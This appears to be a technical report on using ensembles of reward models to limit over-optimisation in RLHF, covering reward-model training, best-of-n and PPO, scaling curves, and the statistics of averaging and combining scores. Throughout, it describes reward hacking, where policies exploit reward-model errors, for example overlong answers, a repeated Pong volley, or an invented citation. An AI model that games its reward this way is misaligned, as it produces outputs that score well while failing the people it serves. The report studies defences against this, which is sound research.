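# Reward-model ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

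## How a learned reward gets over-optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these comparisons and so to score any response. The language model, called the policy in this role, is then trained to produce responses that score well. But the score is only an estimate of what people want. If the policy trains against it for long enough, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

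One defence against over-optimisation is a reward-model ensemble, in which the developer trains several reward models and combines their scores. A response that one model overrates then gets a lower reward if the others score it correctly. Whether this works depends on the kinds of errors the models make and how those errors affect the policy, both of which follow from the ordinary RLHF pipeline.

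### From comparisons to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the response an annotator preferred, and the one they rejected. Annotators compare responses instead of grading them because people find it easier to be consistent that way. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found this when they trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

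Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a score r(x,y), and the probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 depends only on the difference:

p = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

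To fit the scores, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a language model with supervised fine-tuning on summaries of Reddit posts, added a layer that outputs a single number, and minimised the average of

−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

over their human comparisons, with y⁺ the preferred summary. A reward model that scores both summaries the same has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on that pair. A two-point lead for the right summary brings the loss down to 0.13; a two-point lead for the wrong one puts it at 2.13. (Only differences enter the loss, so a reward model can shift every score on a prompt by the same amount at no cost.)

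A learned reward is only a decent match for human preferences. On news articles, which were absent from its training data, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers 66.5 per cent of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other. It also favoured longer summaries. When a small edit improved a summary and made it shorter, people chose the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time and the reward model only 62.6 per cent. Such a bias does limited harm when the reward model only ranks ordinary summaries, but it matters much more when a policy is trained to maximise the model's score.

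### Best-of-n and PPO

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. It draws n responses from the reference policy (the language model before optimisation), scores them all, and keeps the top one, without any further training.

The usual measure of how far this moves the output is the KL divergence: the average, over responses from the optimised policy π, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the calculation is short. Place each response by the fraction u of reference responses that score below it. On that scale a single draw has density 1 and the best of n has density n·u^(n−1), so the log-ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, which leaves

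KL = log n − (n−1)/n

That comes to about 0.2 nats at n = 2, 3.2 at n = 64 and 8.4 at n = 12,500. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, stopped at n = 12,500 because generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which the literature had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its counter-example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above tacitly assumes that the n draws are all different. If the most likely response has probability δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so at n = 12,500 it is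 accurate if every response has a probability far below one in 300 million. Long answers should usually meet that condition, but one-word answers do not.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the model itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters in many small steps to make high-scoring responses likelier. Stiennon and colleagues, like most people since, gave PPO this reward to maximise:

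R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence, which is why it is called the KL penalty. In the usual implementation, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the policy receives the reward model's score once, at the end of the response, and the penalty on each token as it produces it. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

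The policy that maximises this objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β), a standard result that Beirami and colleagues restate. The exponential makes the policy very sensitive to errors in the reward model. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one of them by one point, the optimal policy produces the overrated one e^(1/β) times as often as the other. That is about 7 times as often at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

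### Why the errors surface

Suppose the reward model had no systematic faults, only noise, so that the proxy reward (the learned score that stands in for what people want) equalled the true reward plus an independent random error. Choosing the highest-scoring response would then partly select for lucky errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out that if the true reward and the error are both normally distributed, the fraction of any lead in proxy reward that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, a response that scores three points above average can be expected to be only one and a half points better than average. This is the winner's curse from auctions, and it is fairly mild on its own because true reward still rises with proxy reward, at half the rate in this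 example.

Quality most likely falls because the comparisons stay fixed while the policy's outputs change. Among ordinary answers, the longer ones may well be better, so a reward model that learns "longer is better" will predict the comparisons well. A policy trained against it then writes answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues report overlong answers in other experiments of theirs. Christiano and colleagues found a stranger case in the video game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

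A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons gives little warning of over-optimisation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same set of Reddit summary comparisons, varying only the random seeds. Within each size, held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when one model picked the best of n summaries, the other models gave that summary a lower score than the model that picked it. As PPO training went on, the models also agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's outputs. The training comparisons had determined how the models scored familiar text but not unfamiliar text, and an ensemble relies on the resulting disagreement.

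A careful developer cannot, in general, avoid the problem by using one sufficiently good proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is hackable unless it and the true reward rank all policies in the same order or one of the two is constant. But training passes through only a few of those policies, so one has to measure how much optimisation a given proxy can withstand.

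To measure over-optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model at a range of values of β and asked labellers to compare the outputs with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the outputs, according to the labellers. As optimisation increased, labellers preferred the outputs less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences.

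### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Tracing such a curve in detail takes far more human labels than anyone wants to pay for, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a model. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the true reward and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of those labels and held out the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score during the process. The models are small and old by now, but the quantitative study of over-optimisation starts with this experiment, and Coste and colleagues reused its design almost unchanged to test ensembles.

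Gold reward rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the initial policy's average score to zero. Two formulas then fit the gold curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Each method has its own values of a and b. (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but this report uses Latin letters to avoid confusion with the β of the KL penalty.) They found the formulas by trying out candidates, not by deriving them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

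In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial slope, which is the gold reward gained per unit of d before the errors have much effect. In the reinforcement-learning formula, a is the gold reward at d = 1. (That formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it probably fails near the origin.) The coefficient b sets how fast the gain wears off. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues use the two mechanisms above to interpret the coefficients. They attribute the amount by which a falls short of the proxy's slope to selection for noise, and b mostly to the move away from the training data. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not measure the mechanisms separately.

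The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, a − 2b·d, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the KL divergence is a²/(4b²) and the gold reward is a²/(4b). (A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the position of the maximum.) The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For example, the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25 give a peak of 1 at 4 nats, or n of about 150. Halving b doubles the height of the peak and moves it to 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. A modest improvement in robustness can therefore push the peak beyond any practical n, and an experiment that finds no decline may have stopped before reaching it.

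For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times d. The gain then falls more gently, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

KL divergences are not directly comparable between best-of-n and PPO. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows only with log n. PPO builds each step on the last, and without a penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gold reward therefore rose and then fell at much larger KL divergences under PPO. When gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked far more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak. In these runs, a KL penalty acted much like stopping PPO early.

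Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count; for PPO, one value of a fitted all sizes and only b varied. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons, below which the reward models barely beat chance. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as much data did. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a smaller one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

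These are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winning answer was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, which shows over-optimisation because the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. But at n = 30,000 the winner was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.95 with the proxy and 0.55 with the gold model, both higher than the sponge's scores.

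The set-up cannot detect errors in the gold model itself. If people are fooled by confident nonsense, and the gold model has learned to reward it, then confident nonsense counts as quality in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that gold and proxy models may resemble each other more than either resembles a person.

Later work found that over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, and used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

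Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, namely how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons M. In a simplified model where responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, they prove that no policy within a KL budget K can gain more than

s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, nothing is known about the others, and the best of m normal draws grows only like √(2·log m). Real reward models do generalise to responses outside their data, so the experiment matters more than the proof. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 noiseless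 comparisons, the peak gold reward followed √(log M) closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99). For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted almost as well. Returns diminish quickly on either curve, with √(log M) rising by only about 40 per cent over that five-hundred-fold range.

In theory, new labels on the policy's current outputs help more than extra labels of the original kind. Gao and colleagues considered retraining the reward model k times during the policy's training, each time on comparisons of its current outputs. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the final gold reward rises by b·d·log k. Christiano and colleagues drew the same conclusion from Pong. But each round needs new human labels, whereas an ensemble needs only more computing on the labels that a developer already has, which is a large part of its appeal.

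### Where the ensemble idea came from

The suggestion to combine several rewards is older than RLHF for language models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list possible defences against reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well. Along with capping the reward and adversarial training, they suggest combining multiple rewards, which may be harder to hack and more robust than a single one.

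A year later Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of reward predictors, though not really as a defence, because nothing in their method lowered the reward of behaviour on which the predictors disagreed. By default they trained three predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, then put the outputs on a common scale and averaged them. To choose which clips to show people next, they generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent off the ones on which the predictors differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

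Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. A deep ensemble is several copies of one neural network, each trained on the same data from a different random starting point. The average of their predictions tends to be more accurate than a single network's prediction, and the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty, typically wider on inputs unlike the training data. Coste and colleagues name this work as an inspiration and likewise trained every reward model on all of the data instead of a resample.

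The other part is pessimism, from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try new actions. An agent that maximises its estimated reward tends to choose actions that the record hardly covers, because that is where the overestimates are. The standard remedy is to maximise a cautious estimate, which is the expected reward minus an allowance for uncertainty. Training against a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons poses much the same problem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed in 2023, in a result that Aouad and colleagues summarise, that with linear rewards a policy trained on the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, given a condition on how well the data cover the relevant responses. The allowance can be calculated for a linear reward, but there is no ready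 calculation for a neural network with billions of parameters, so the spread of an ensemble's scores is used instead.

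## What averaging does to reward errors

Averaging the scores of several reward models shrinks the errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share, which limits what an averaging ensemble can do.

### Three parts of a score

Let r_j(x,y) be the score that member j, one of J reward models, gives to response y on prompt x. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an August preprint, write it as

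r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)

Here q is the true quality of the response. The prompt-level offset b_j is the amount by which member j overrates responses to this prompt on average. The response-level error e_j is the rest of that member's error, so it averages to zero over the responses that the policy might give. If a member overrates every answer to a prompt by one point, that point is part of the offset, while any tendency to overrate long answers more than short ones is part of the response-level error.

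The offset is partly arbitrary, because the Bradley-Terry loss allows each member to have a different constant for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. When a developer averages the scores, the offset does no harm. It shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, so best-of-n picks the same response. The optimal policy under a KL penalty also stays the same, because the offset becomes a constant factor that cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

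Prompt-level effects can still make a scorer look better than it is, because an optimiser compares responses to the same prompt and only response-level differences in score affect that comparison. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in its scores. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21 per cent of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would achieve.

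### The variance of the mean error

Fix the reward models and let the response vary. Suppose that each member's response-level error has variance σ², and that the correlation between two members' errors, averaged over all pairs, is ρ. (This assumes that the scores share a common scale. Afrin and Shihab shift and rescale each member's scores using separate data, since otherwise the member with the widest spread would dominate the mean.)

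Write ē for the mean of the J errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances of σ², and J(J−1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives

Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J)

The variance of the averaged error is σ²/J if the models' errors are uncorrelated and σ² if they are identical, the same as for one model. For correlations in between, the variance falls towards ρσ² as J grows but never gets below it.

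If the errors have the form e_j = c + u_j, where c is a shared error with variance ρσ² and the u_j are independent private errors with variance (1−ρ)σ², averaging divides the private variance by J but leaves c unchanged.

The first few ensemble members provide most of the benefit. Whatever the value of ρ, J members remove a fraction (J−1)/J of the variance that averaging could remove, which is half with two members, 80 per cent with five and 90 per cent with ten. After that, making the members more different reduces the variance more than adding members does. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, five members leave a variance of 0.6 and fifty leave 0.51, whereas five members with ρ = 0.3 leave 0.44.

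The effective number of members,

J/(1 + (J−1)ρ)

is the number of independent members whose mean would have the same variance. Five members are worth 1.67 independent ones at ρ = 0.5 and 1.19 at ρ = 0.8. The ceiling is 1/ρ, so even an unlimited supply of members is worth only 2 in one case and 1.25 in the other. The formula goes back to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of language models acting as judges.

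Members trained with independent random seeds do not necessarily have independent errors. A formula that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996, and that *DICE* (2021) restates, helps explain why. It splits the expected squared error of an averaged prediction into the squared average bias, 1/J times the average variance, and (1 − 1/J) times the average covariance. Those averages are taken over repeated trainings, whereas the variances above are taken over responses to one prompt. If every training run on a given dataset produces a reward model that favours longer responses, that error is a bias over repeated trainings and a shared error over responses, where it raises ρ. Adding members does not remove it in either case.

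### Why selection matters more than average error

Variance describes the error on a typical response, but an optimiser tends to select responses with large positive errors, as in the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions. In their simplest case, three options have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces this example. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average excess is 1.54.

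In the general proof, the winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, because the option with the highest estimate wins. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the winner's true value. So, on average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

Real differences in quality reduce the expected overrating. When the true values are −1, 0 and 1 instead of all the same, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the 0.54 figure, replacing an erroneous 0.22.

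Errors shared between options also weaken this effect. If two equally good options are each overrated or underrated by a fixed amount, independently and with equal chances, the higher estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time. If their errors always match, it is too high only half the time, and there is no overrating on average. A prompt-level offset is one such shared error, since it is the same for every response. Correlation between responses therefore limits how much error selection can exploit. It is separate from ρ, the correlation between ensemble members, which limits how much error averaging can remove.

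Afrin and Shihab put a number on the damage for best-of-n. Their bound rests on the assumption that the members' errors are jointly sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that no weighted sum of the errors has heavier tails than a normal variable with a stated variance. For the mean error, the condition is

E[e^(λē)] ≤ e^(λ²v/2) for every λ

where v is the error variance in the direction of the mean. For normal errors v equals Var(ē). For other errors it may be larger, and measuring the variance does not establish that the condition holds. (Heavy-tailed errors violate it.)

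Given the condition, the expected overrating of the selected response, meaning its mean score minus its true quality, is at most the average offset plus

√(2v·log n)

The selected response's error cannot exceed the largest of the n errors, so it is enough to bound that maximum. For any positive λ, e^(λ·max) is no larger than the sum of the n terms e^(λē), whose expectation is at most n·e^(λ²v/2). The exponential is convex, so e raised to λ times the expected maximum obeys the same limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

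E[max] ≤ (log n)/λ + λv/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·log n/v), where it equals the bound. Nothing in the argument requires the n responses to have independent errors.

With σ = 1, n = 64, normal errors and no offset, the bound is 2.88 for a single reward model. Averaging five members lowers it to 1.29 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 2.23 if the correlation ρ is 0.5 and 2.64 if it is 0.8. With unlimited members, the bound would be 2.04 at ρ = 0.5 and 2.58 at ρ = 0.8.

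If a single model reaches a given bound at n samples, an ensemble reaches the same bound at n raised to the power of its effective number of members. For n = 64, an ensemble of five reaches it at about 140 samples when ρ = 0.8, 1,024 when ρ = 0.5, and about a billion when ρ = 0. Going from 64 to 1,024 samples increases the KL divergence from 3.2 to 5.9 nats.

### Overrating and lost quality

An overrated winner may still be the best response available. If all 64 responses are equally good, the winner's score is too high, but choosing it loses no quality. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns picking the best treatment in a randomised experiment, separates the overrating of the chosen option from the regret, the quality lost by not choosing the best one, and finds that the right correction depends on which matters to the decision-maker. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected regret by 2√(2v·log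 n), twice the bound on overrating. Because the selected response scored higher than the truly best one, its shortfall in quality cannot exceed the difference between their errors, and any offset common to both cancels out of that difference.

Both bounds are loose. The last two columns below show the expected values for the same example, assuming that true quality is also normally distributed, with variance 1, and is independent of the errors. A perfect judge would pick a response 2.34 standard deviations above average.

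| Reward models | v | Effective number | Bound on overrating | Expected overrating | True quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 2.88 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Five, ρ = 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 2.64 | 1.45 | 1.73 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.23 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 2.14 |

At ρ = 0.5, the ensemble cuts the overrating by a third but raises the quality of the chosen response by only 12 per cent. A developer who judged the ensemble by the reduction in overrating would therefore overestimate how much it improved the responses. Afrin and Shihab simulated the same normal model with up to eight members and 32 responses. Across 120 settings, the expected overrating never exceeded 56 per cent of its bound, and the regret never exceeded 12 per cent of its bound. The simulation checks the mathematics, but it cannot show that real reward models behave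 this way.

The normal model holds the distribution of errors fixed, so the true quality of the pick keeps rising with n, at a reduced rate. This is plainly unrealistic, since true quality eventually fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that choose each new response based on earlier scores, but only if the next error still averages zero and stays sub-Gaussian given everything that came before. They acknowledge that repeated policy training can break this condition. Under PPO, the formulas are therefore a guide to which errors survive averaging, but the guarantee probably does not apply.

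### What disagreement measures

The obvious warning sign to use is disagreement between the members about a response, measured by D, the average squared distance of their scores from the mean score. The response's true quality is part of every score, so it cancels out of D. An offset shared by all members also cancels, but offsets that differ between members add to D.

When there are no offsets, an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995 holds for every single response:

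ē² = (average of the e_j²) − D

*Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) uses the ambiguity decomposition to explain why an averaged prediction has a smaller squared error than its members have on average. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that this is the bias-variance decomposition applied to a fixed set of models rather than to all the models that training might have produced.

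So D is the part of the squared error that averaging has removed, and it doesn't measure how much remains. Suppose two members overrate a response by 3 points and 1 point. The mean is off by 2, and D is 1. If one member instead overrates the response by 1 point and the other underrates it by 1 point, D is again 1, but the mean is correct.

Averaging the identity over responses gives the expected disagreement:

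E[D] = σ² − Var(ē) = σ²(1−ρ)(J−1)/J

For five members with σ = 1, the disagreement D is 0.8 at ρ = 0, 0.4 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.16 at ρ = 0.8. The variance left in the mean is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84 respectively. If individual accuracy stays the same, the ensemble whose members agree most has the largest remaining error. Low disagreement can also mean all the members are accurate, and D alone does not distinguish the two cases.

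If the errors are normally distributed, with the same variances and the same correlation on every response, disagreement between the members is statistically independent of the error left after averaging. Disagreement about a response is then no guide to whether the members' mean is too high, and subtracting a penalty for it would only add noise to the choice. Such a penalty can help if errors of all kinds are larger on some responses than on others, as seems likely in practice, for instance because some responses are less like the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues saw agreement fall during PPO, which suggests that the private errors grew, but the members' scores could not show whether the shared errors grew as well.

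### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that this limit has nothing to do with how cleverly one analyses the scores. Take any function h(x,y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add h to the true quality, and subtract it from every member's error. Each score becomes

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j

which is what it was before. The errors still average zero, as the set-up requires, and disagreement is the same on every response. But the mean error has changed from ē to ē − h.

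Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, one long and one short, and all five ensemble members score the long one +1 and the short one −1. The members may all be correct, with the long response two points better. The two responses may instead be equally good, with every member overrating the long one by a point and underrating the short one by a point. The short one might even be two points better. The scores are the same in all three cases, so any statistic computed from them is also the same.

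Adding more members trained in the same way would not solve this problem, and neither would a better rule for combining the scores. A developer also cannot estimate ρ from the correlation between the members' scores, because true quality makes the scores rise and fall together too. The developer has to either assume something about the shared error, such as that it depends only on length, or get the information from outside the ensemble.

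### What an outside measure adds

An outside measure is anything that tracks true quality without relying on the ensemble members, such as fresh human ratings or an exact check of a mathematical answer. Subtracting it from each member's score estimates that member's error, and these estimates can be used to calculate σ², ρ and the variance of the mean. The human comparisons in the training data partly serve as an outside measure, but only for responses like those that people compared.

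A noisy measure introduces a difficulty of its own. Suppose it equals q + η, where η is an independent error with variance τ². Each member's estimated error is then e_j − η. The same η enters all of them, so it looks exactly like an error that the members share. It adds τ² to every variance and every covariance, and so adds τ² to the estimated variance of the mean, while disagreement stays the same. The apparent correlation is

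(ρσ² + τ²)/(σ² + τ²)

If five members had uncorrelated errors of variance 1 and were checked against an equally noisy measure, their errors would appear to have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. The developer would conclude that averaging the five members divides the error variance by 1.67, when it actually divides it by five.

Two outside measures can correct this if their errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. The developer estimates the members' errors once with each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates. The noise terms drop out because they don't covary. Afrin and Shihab simulated four members whose mean error had a true variance of 0.625. A single measure with τ² = 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while the two-measure method gave 0.623.

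Independence is hard to achieve when the measures are themselves language models. An exact checker and a held-out judge are a more credible pair than two judges trained on similar data. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble members, so they also compared responses with a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen those data.

A measure that makes the same mistakes as the ensemble members understates their shared error, whereas a noisy measure overstates it. If the measure overrates long answers by as much as every member does, subtracting its scores from theirs removes that shared error, and the ensemble appears to have only private errors, which averaging can fix. A gold reward model that resembles the proxies can mislead in this way, so a simulated test may make an ensemble look more effective than it would be against people's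 judgements.

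## Rules for combining the scores

An ensemble of J reward models gives each response J scores, but best-of-n and PPO need a single reward. The rule for combining the scores determines how many models must overrate a bad response before the policy gains by producing it.

Coste and colleagues combined the reward models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum (worst-case optimisation) or the mean minus λ times the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). Eisenstein and colleagues used the mean, the minimum, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation.

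Suppose five members score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2. Response B gets 3.5, 3.4, 3.6, 3.3 and 0.2. Assume for now that a score of 2 means the same thing whichever member gives it.

| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.04 | 2.80 | B |
| Median | 2.00 | 3.40 | B |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.20 | A |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 2.04 | 2.63 | B |
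| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.03 | 1.95 | A |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.94 | 1.50 | A |

The variance here is the disagreement D from the previous section. It is 0.01 for A and 1.70 for B. With the variance penalty, A scores higher than B once λ exceeds about 0.45.

### The mean and the median

The mean gives every member equal weight and works best when the members' errors are independent and similar in size. But the policy can still gain reward by exploiting an error in one member. If one of five members overrates a response by ten points and the other four score it correctly, the mean is two points too high. Coste and colleagues therefore don't count the mean as a conservative rule.

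The median requires only that most members be roughly right. Two of the five can be wrong by any amount without pulling the median outside the range of the other three scores, so a response gains little when only one or two members overrate it. But a correct minority has equally little influence. The fifth member could score response B at −50 and the median would still be 3.4. The median is also noisier than the mean when no member is badly wrong. With independent normal errors of variance σ², the median of five scores has an error variance of 0.29σ², against 0.20σ² for the mean, so its precision is between that of a mean of three scores and a mean of four.

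### The minimum

The minimum rule uses the lowest score in the ensemble as the reward. Coste and colleagues point out that this reward does not exceed a response's true quality as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. The rule also has no coefficient to tune.

Taking the lowest score lets any one member lower the ensemble's score. If one member wrongly penalises numbered lists, the ensemble penalises them too. The lowest of five scores is also noisy, with an error variance of 0.45σ² under the same assumptions, roughly that of the mean of two members' scores.

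The minimum of five scores is on average 1.16σ below the true quality, and the gap grows with the size of the ensemble, reaching 1.54σ with ten members. Lowering every response's score by the same amount changes no decisions. But if the members' private errors are larger on unfamiliar responses, taking the minimum lowers the scores of those responses more, so it in effect penalises spread.

### Penalties for spread

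The other two rules explicitly discount the score when members disagree. This makes sense if the mean is more likely to be too high in those cases, or at least if avoiding that risk is worth giving up some reward.

The variance and the standard deviation are in different units, so rescaling the scores affects the two penalties differently. If every score in the example is halved, the mean minus the standard deviation is still higher for A. But halving the scores quarters the variance, and with the variance penalty at λ = 0.5, B now scores higher than A, by 1.19 to 1.02. A value of λ tuned on one set of reward models may therefore be wrong for another set with a wider or narrower range of scores. Dividing by J−1 instead of J when calculating the variance, as some papers do, also raises the variance penalty by a quarter for five members.

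Suppose all five members give a response the same score, and the policy then makes a change that raises some members' scores by two points without improving the response's quality. The table compares what the rules block by showing how much reward the policy gains from this change under each rule.

| Members that overrate the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
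| Median | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| Mean − standard deviation | −0.40 | −0.18 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

No rule helps when all five members make the same mistake. Short of that, only the minimum holds out against four.

The variance penalty is too small to cancel the gain from small exploits, because the variance grows with the square of the overrating while the mean grows in proportion to it. With λ = 0.5, the policy can gain at most 0.125 points by exploiting a single member, when that member overrates the response by 1.25. With λ = 0.1, it can gain up to 0.625. The standard deviation also grows in proportion to the overrating, and in this example it always outweighs the gain from exploiting one or two members.

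Under both penalties, raising one member's score can lower the reward. This happens under the variance penalty once that score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, and under the standard-deviation rule once it is more than one standard deviation above. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 give a reward of −1 under the standard-deviation rule, and also under the variance penalty at λ = 0.5. A response that all five members score at 0 would get a higher reward, although no member scores it higher. This is a useful deterrent if the 5 is a mistake, but if it reflects a real merit that the other members missed, the policy learns to avoid that merit.

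### The lone dissenter

The choice between A and B depends on the fifth member's 0.2, and the ten scores can't show whether that low score is correct. B may cite a source that does not exist, and the other four members may have learned to reward citations whether or not they are real. In that case the low score is correct, and taking the minimum stops an exploit. But B may instead be an excellent answer in a format that appeared in the fifth member's training data only in rejected responses, in which case taking the minimum discards the better answer.

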